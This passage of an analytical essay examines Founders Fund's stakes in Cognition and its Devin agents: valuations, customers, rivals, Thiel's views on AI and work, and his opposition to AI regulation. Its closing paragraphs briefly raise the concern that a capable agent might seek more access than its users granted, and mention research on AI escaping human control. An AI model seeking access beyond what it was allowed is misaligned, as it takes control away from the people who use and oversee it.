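The last column shows upper limits because Cognition has also given shares to employees and may have paid for Windsurf partly in shares. Some of the announced amounts are also minimums. The calculation uses $100 million for the March 2025 round and assumes that every valuation included the new money, but other reasonable assumptions change the results only slightly.

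If Founders Fund, like investors as a group, put most of its money in at higher prices, its overall return must be far below 169-fold. An investor who had supplied all $596 million in these three rounds would now own shares worth about $11.9 billion, 20 times the amount invested. Founders Fund shared the rounds with others in unknown proportions, so its own multiple could be higher or lower, and its gain is unrealized until it sells its shares.

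### Customers and competitors

The largest deployment that Cognition has described is at the bank Citi, where 14,000 engineers have access to Devin. Cognition says this has cut spending on technology vendors by 30%, a return of more than 20 times the cost, and links to the transcript of Citi's third-quarter earnings call. It did not explain whether the 30% applied to all of Citi's vendors or only to some contracts, or how it separated Devin's effect from other cuts.

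In May 2026, Cognition reported that Mercedes-Benz had cut a project to modernise old software from eight months to eight days, and that the Brazilian bank Itaú was fixing 70% of its security vulnerabilities automatically. *Cognition raises over $3B at a $78B valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the clothing retailer Gap credited Devin with recovering "millions in sales" by helping it fix website problems. These are selected successes, reported without enough detail for an outsider to verify. Most involve the repetitive, easily checked work that suits Devin. Security work now makes up about 20% of Devin's sessions.

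The rival editor Cursor grew much larger than Cognition. In July 2025 its annualised revenue was about $500 million, more than three times that of Cognition and Windsurf combined. SpaceX announced in June 2026 that it would buy Cursor's maker, Anysphere, for $60 billion in shares, and apparently completed the purchase in August. Days later SpaceX approached Cognition, which did not pursue a deal.

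The Cursor sale is the best available check on Cognition's valuation. Everything-PR puts Cursor's annualised revenue in early June at about $4 billion, twice the figure for February. SpaceX therefore paid about 15 times revenue for a company that was growing roughly as fast as Cognition. Cognition's investors have since paid 56 times revenue. They may expect better profit margins or longer growth, or think SpaceX got a bargain. Cognition would need a run-rate of $5.2 billion for its $78 billion valuation to equal 15 times revenue. It would reach that in eight or nine months if revenue kept growing by 17% a month, but few companies keep growing that fast as they get larger.

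Cognition also competes with suppliers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell coding agents. Anthropic's treatment of Windsurf in 2025 showed how quickly a supplier can cut off a model that customers want. Cognition says its independence is an advantage because it can pick the best or cheapest model for each task, while a model developer has to favour its own. Wang made the same argument to Axios and expected competition between developers to push prices down. Cognition has also trained its own models, and by May 2026 one of them, SWE-1.6, was the most used in Windsurf, which reduces but does not end the company's dependence on other developers.

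Smaller rivals are raising money too. Factory, which also makes coding agents, raised $200 million at a $5 billion valuation in September 2026. Andrew Sugrue of Avenir, which has put about $1 billion into Cognition, called coding "the largest market of AI". Several companies could do well in a market that size.

### From one engineer to teams of agents

Cognition launched Devin in 2024 as a single AI software engineer. By May 2026 it was writing about an engineer's "army of Devins", and in September about "swarms of agents" directed by people who work more like architects. Cognition had also enabled Devin to break a large task into parts and delegate them to other Devins, each running on its own virtual machine. Devin could schedule its own recurring sessions, and customers could set it to start work in response to events in other systems, such as a message in the chat service Slack.

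Between the September and December rounds, Cognition launched Devin Bots, each of which continuously maintains a whole area of a company's software without waiting for someone to assign each task. Cognition called Bots its fastest-growing product yet. The company's examples are keeping an Android app's features in line with the iPhone version, turning every bug report into a fix, and keeping the response time for 99% of requests under 150 milliseconds. The first and last give the agent a standard to check its work against. All three examples are more ambitious than the tasks of 2024, but they don't show that a Bot can decide what a product should do. No outside test of the Bots has appeared yet.

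Cognition says its agents will not make programmers redundant. Wu told TechCrunch in May 2026 that agents should not replace them, and in its funding announcement that month the company looked forward to "a world with many more software engineers". Stripe's *Cognition CEO Scott Wu on the evolution of AI coding agests* describes Cognition's view of the future as "not a zero-sum game" between engineers and agents. A company profile published by the conference organiser Web Directions says Cognition will expand human capacity, "not by replacing meaningful work".

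The argument for this prediction is that the world wants far more software than engineers can build, so cheaper software will lead to more projects and more work for people who can direct agents. That could well happen, but Cognition has a reason to favour the prediction, since engineers often help decide whether their employer buys Devin. Its own sales figures are also partly evidence against it. If the technology vendors on which Citi is spending less include outsourcing firms, some of the money saved previously paid for programmers' work.

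## What the investment shows about Founders Fund's view of AI agents

Founders Fund has said almost nothing in public about why it invested in Cognition. The Wall Street Journal reported that Thiel helped lead the first investment, but it named no other partner and quoted nobody from the firm. Cognition listed Founders Fund first among its lead investors in December 2026, but included no comment from the firm. Founders Fund has also made no known statement about coding agents or how they will affect programmers' jobs. The available evidence is the firm's spending and Thiel's remarks about AI in general, which are his own views.

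### Thiel on AI and work

In 2024, the year of the first two Cognition rounds, Thiel told the economist Tyler Cowen that AI would be "worse for the math people than the word people". According to Gairola (2026), in *Peter Thiel Once Explained Why His Intuition On AI Defies Mainstream Thinking*, Thiel expected AI to weaken credentials based on mathematical skill more than influence gained through writing. Programmers are arguably math people, so he may have expected AI to hurt them too. But he was discussing status among elites, so the remark is weak evidence of whether he thought an agent could do an engineer's job.

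He was more direct in The Spectator's *‘I’ve been allergic to AI for a long time’* (2025). AI might complement human labour, he said, but was "probably more of a substitute than a complement", and it would feel zero-sum to many people. He also thought a few big companies might capture much of the return. He still favoured going ahead, because if society had no other source of growth "we would be out of our minds not to take it". Asked whether AI was a bubble, he compared it with the overbuilding of fibre-optic networks in the 1990s, then suggested that returns might instead be high because AI could automate "certain workflows", which is much narrower than automating whole jobs.

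Thiel has argued for years that technological progress outside computing has been slow since the 1970s. In September 2026 he told the German publisher Mathias Döpfner that he had changed his mind "to some extent", according to a summary of the interview, *Peter Thiel* (2026). He said people were now debating whether AI was moving too fast.

### Stakes in Cognition's suppliers and competitors

Founders Fund owned shares in OpenAI by March 2024. In 2025 it committed at least $1 billion more to OpenAI's $40 billion funding round, according to Techmeme's summary of a report in The Information. In February 2026 it made its first direct investment in Anthropic, as one of five co-leads of a $30 billion round at a post-money valuation of $380 billion. Few other investors hold large stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TechCrunch's account, reposted by Observatorio Global UDLAP. TBPN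 Digest's *Anthropic closes $30B round at $350B valuation* (2026), a talk show summary and a weaker source, reports that Founders Fund also holds a position in Elon Musk's xAI.

| Company | Relation to Cognition | What Founders Fund is known to hold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Supplies models, sells a rival agent | A stake by March 2024, $1 billion or more committed in 2025 |
| Anthropic | Supplies models, sells a rival agent | A stake since February 2026, size not public |
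| Windsurf | Cognition bought it in 2025 | A stake before the purchase, size not public |
| SpaceX | Bought the maker of Cursor, a rival editor | An early investment, present size not public |

SpaceX agreed to pay for Cursor's maker in shares, so if Founders Fund has kept its SpaceX stake, it also owns a small part of Cognition's largest startup rival. Founders Fund has money in the model developers, an agent and possibly two editors, so it has not committed to one prediction about how people will write software.

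The amounts suggest that Cognition was not the firm's largest AI investment. In 2025 Founders Fund raised $4.6 billion to invest in mature startups. The Information reported in 2026 that the firm had already spent the money on seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Cognition and Ramp, which makes software for managing company spending. The average investment was $600 million. The one in Cognition was probably smaller, because the whole September 2025 round raised a little over $400 million and Latham & Watkins (2025) named nine other investors in it. Founders Fund would have had to buy shares in another round or from existing owners as well to reach the average.

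### A few large positions

The firm's usual method is to put a lot of money into a few companies and then add more to the ones that do well. The reasoning is that venture investments pay off unevenly. Suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of ten startups. Six fail, three return the original money and one grows thirtyfold. The fund ends with $330 million, $300 million of it from one company. Doubling the investment in that company would have added far more than avoiding one of the failures.

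A firm that invests again in a successful company pays a higher price, so its later money grows by a smaller multiple but can still earn more in total. By the estimates given earlier for Cognition, the $21 million invested in the first round was worth at most about $3.5 billion by December 2026. The $175 million invested in the second round had grown by a much smaller multiple but was worth up to $5.6 billion.

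Founders Fund's history explains why it trusts large bets on a few companies. A history of the firm from the newsletter The Generalist, reposted by ChainCatcher, credits concentrated bets on companies such as SpaceX, Palantir and Facebook for the returns of its 2007, 2010 and 2011 funds, which were 26.5, 15.2 and 15 times the money invested. The title of Sourcery's interview with Brian Singerman, who spent 17 years at the firm, shows how much can depend on one company: *If SpaceX Didn't Work, Founders Fund Wouldn't Exist*. The firm's largest investment is in Anduril, a maker of military technology. By mid-2025 it had put in $1.4 billion for a stake worth $5.3 billion, according to Gabriele's *No Rivals* (2025). It bought more in 2026, according to Hornstein's *Founders Fund Takes a Bigger Bite of Anduril*.

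Founders Fund's repeated investments in Cognition look much like those in Anduril, which sells something completely different. Under this method, repeated investments would have made sense for almost any company that kept growing, so the Cognition investments alone are weak evidence of what Founders Fund thinks about agents.

Four explanations are more specific and worth testing. Founders Fund may expect agents to do whole jobs, or it may have backed Cognition's founders regardless of what they were building. It may think that a company built on other developers' models can keep a lasting share of the profit. Or it may have followed a rising price. These explanations can overlap, and the firm's reasons may have changed between 2024 and 2026.

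### Agents that do whole jobs

When Cognition launched Devin as an AI software engineer, The Wall Street Journal reported that some investors thought it could foreshadow widespread automation of software development. The Journal did not name them, so it is unclear whether they included anyone at Founders Fund. Thiel's remark about substitution also fits this explanation, but he made it in December 2025, more than a year and a half after the first investment.

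Founders Fund had also invested in Windsurf, an editor designed to help human programmers, which suggests that the firm was not convinced programmers would soon become unnecessary. Cognition itself expects that engineers will still be needed to direct agents.

To justify Cognition's $78 billion valuation in December 2026, investors need to expect a very large market, but it could be one in which engineers keep their jobs and use agents heavily. Roughly speaking, Cognition would have to be worth $234 billion for new investors to triple their money, and somewhat more to make up for dilution. At 15 times revenue, roughly what SpaceX paid for Cursor, that requires about $15.6 billion in annual revenue, or 11 times Cognition's present run-rate. Ten million engineers paying $130 a month each would provide it.

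A series of large investments in agents for other occupations, such as accounting or legal work, would be better evidence that Founders Fund expects agents to replace workers. This would be especially true if those companies charged for finished work instead of for each user, because an investor with that expectation would want a share of what employers now spend on wages.

### The founders

Gabriele describes Founders Fund as having a "religious belief" in the importance of outlier founders, and Cognition's medal-winning founders, who started out with a crypto idea, fit that description. According to Contrary Research, Wu has argued that building an AI that can code is "deeply algorithmic" and suits people with the founders' training. Cognition had no meaningful revenue when Founders Fund first invested, so there was little besides the founders to judge.

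Founders Fund's interest in the team is the most convincing explanation for the first $21 million. This explanation would be stronger if the firm had agreed to invest before it saw a working version of Devin, but the date of that decision is not public. Cognition had begun work on the product in 2023, so the partners may well have tried a prototype first. The second investment, which The Information reported after critics had challenged the Upwork video in detail, is also easier to understand if the firm cared more about the team than about one demonstration.

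Yet Founders Fund does not always start with the founders. Anduril grew out of a view about the defence industry. Trae Stephens, a partner at the firm, wanted to back a modern defence company, met more than a hundred startups, decided that none had the right approach, and co-founded one himself. Anthropic is also hard to explain by an interest in founders alone, because Founders Fund first invested in it directly only when it was worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The firm may have had no earlier chance to invest on acceptable terms, but if it cared only about founders, it would have had reason to try much sooner.

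By September 2025, Cognition also had revenue, customers and Windsurf, so faith in Wu was no longer the only reason to invest. If he left, Founders Fund's reaction would show how much of its confidence still depended on him.

### Profit on top of other companies' models

Cognition's suppliers are also its competitors. Founders Fund already knew this was a risk, because it partly owned Windsurf when Anthropic restricted Windsurf's access to Claude. It still led Cognition's September 2025 round, which suggests it thought the risk was manageable.

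There is some reason to agree. The Information reported in October 2025 that Anthropic and OpenAI, which supply models to Cognition, were both using a coding test that Cognition developed. If they need Cognition's test to measure their own models, Cognition probably knows something useful about practical software work that they don't. That knowledge may help Cognition choose models and train its own.

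Thiel's general views on business, however, give reasons to doubt Cognition's prospects. He told The Spectator that failed businesses are alike because they never escape competition with others of the same kind, while "all successful businesses are special in their own way". Cognition has many competitors in coding agents, and its independence from any one model developer sets it apart only modestly. Thiel also thinks a few big companies might capture most of the returns, which would favour the model developers unless Cognition becomes one of those few.

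Founders Fund's investments in the suppliers are only a limited hedge. At Anthropic's $380 billion valuation, $600 million would have bought about 0.16% of the company. In Cognition's April 2024 round, $40 million would have bought 2%. If profit moved from Cognition to Anthropic, an investor with those two stakes would recover less than a tenth of its share of the loss. The best test of whether Cognition can keep its profit is its gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying for models and computing. Investors in the later rounds have presumably seen it, but Cognition has not published it.

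### The rising price

The second 2024 round came a month or so after the first, at nearly six times the valuation, with no change in revenue to explain the difference. The AI industry as a whole was then spending far more than it earned. The venture firm Sequoia, quoted by The Wall Street Journal, estimated that AI companies had spent $50 billion on chips to train models in 2023 and brought in only $3 billion of revenue. Founders Fund could have held back, as some investors did. Mascarenhas and Clark reported in *Some OpenAI Investors Sit Out Share Sale, Reflecting AI Divide* that several well-known venture firms were avoiding many AI startups because of high prices and competition.

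Founders Fund's fundraising has followed the boom. Bloomberg's *Thiel's Founders Fund Raises $6 Billion in Its Largest-Ever Haul* (2026) reported that the firm had raised a new fund for later-stage companies less than a year after its $4.6 billion one. The firm had never raised money again so quickly, but it has not raised a new early-stage fund from investors since 2022. A firm with this much to spend on mature startups has to make big investments at high prices, and in 2026 many of the companies that could take investments that large were in AI.

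But Founders Fund invested in Cognition before the price rose sharply, and as lead investor it helped set the price that others followed. The firm can also be cautious. In 2023, when conditions for startups worsened, it halved its $1.8 billion early-stage fund and set the other half aside for a later one. And $1.5 billion of the new $6 billion belongs to the firm's managers and employees, including Thiel, which gives them a strong reason not to overpay.

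Market momentum probably explains much of the April 2024 round. It is a less convincing explanation for 2026, when Cognition's revenue grew almost as fast as its valuation. A fall in prices would show the difference, because an investor following the market would stop buying, while one with a settled view of Cognition would welcome the discount.

### Regulation and the risks of agents

Founders Fund has no known public position on the risks of autonomous agents or rules for them. Thiel has spoken at length about AI regulation, mostly in lectures on the Antichrist, the deceiver who appears before the end of the world in Christian tradition. He expects a modern Antichrist to pose as a protector who promises peace, safety and an end to technological risk, according to Fortune (2026). He sees a "one-world state" as the danger, though he also considers an Armageddon-style collapse a real possibility.

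In Nashville in September and October 2026, Thiel presented efforts to restrain AI as a path to that kind of central control, according to *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026), which drew on recordings obtained by Politico. *Peter Thiel in Aspen* (Walters, 2026) reported that in June he had accused the pope of inadvertently serving as a "Chinese communist agent" by calling for AI regulation.

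Thiel's worry is a reasonable objection to a world body with the power to decide who may build AI, since nobody could escape its mistakes. It is a much weaker objection to ordinary rules for agents, which a government could impose without any world authority. For example, a government could require companies to run agents in a sandbox or to get a person's approval before an agent moves money. In his reported remarks, Thiel does not address such rules. He also has a financial interest in the outcome, and critics quoted by Fortune have noted that his Antichrist resembles the people who want to regulate his businesses.

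Thiel knows the arguments for worrying about AI. He was an early funder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how advanced AI could escape human control. In 2013 he spoke at the first summit of effective altruism, a movement that treats that risk as one of the world's most important problems. *Thiel on AI & Racing with China*, a post on the forum LessWrong, mentions both. In Nashville he said that the movement's ideology "has brainwashed a significant portion of the people working on AI".

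The firm's investments don't follow these opinions closely. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow improvements in its models' abilities so that safety work could catch up, and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported him. Founders Fund has shares in both companies. A voluntary slowdown is different from regulation, but Tuddenham is right that Thiel increasingly stands apart from the people who build the technology.

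Neither Thiel nor the firm is known to have answered Mowshowitz's concern that a capable agent would eventually seek more access than its users had given it. The concern is more pressing now than in 2024 because Devin Bots can start work unprompted.
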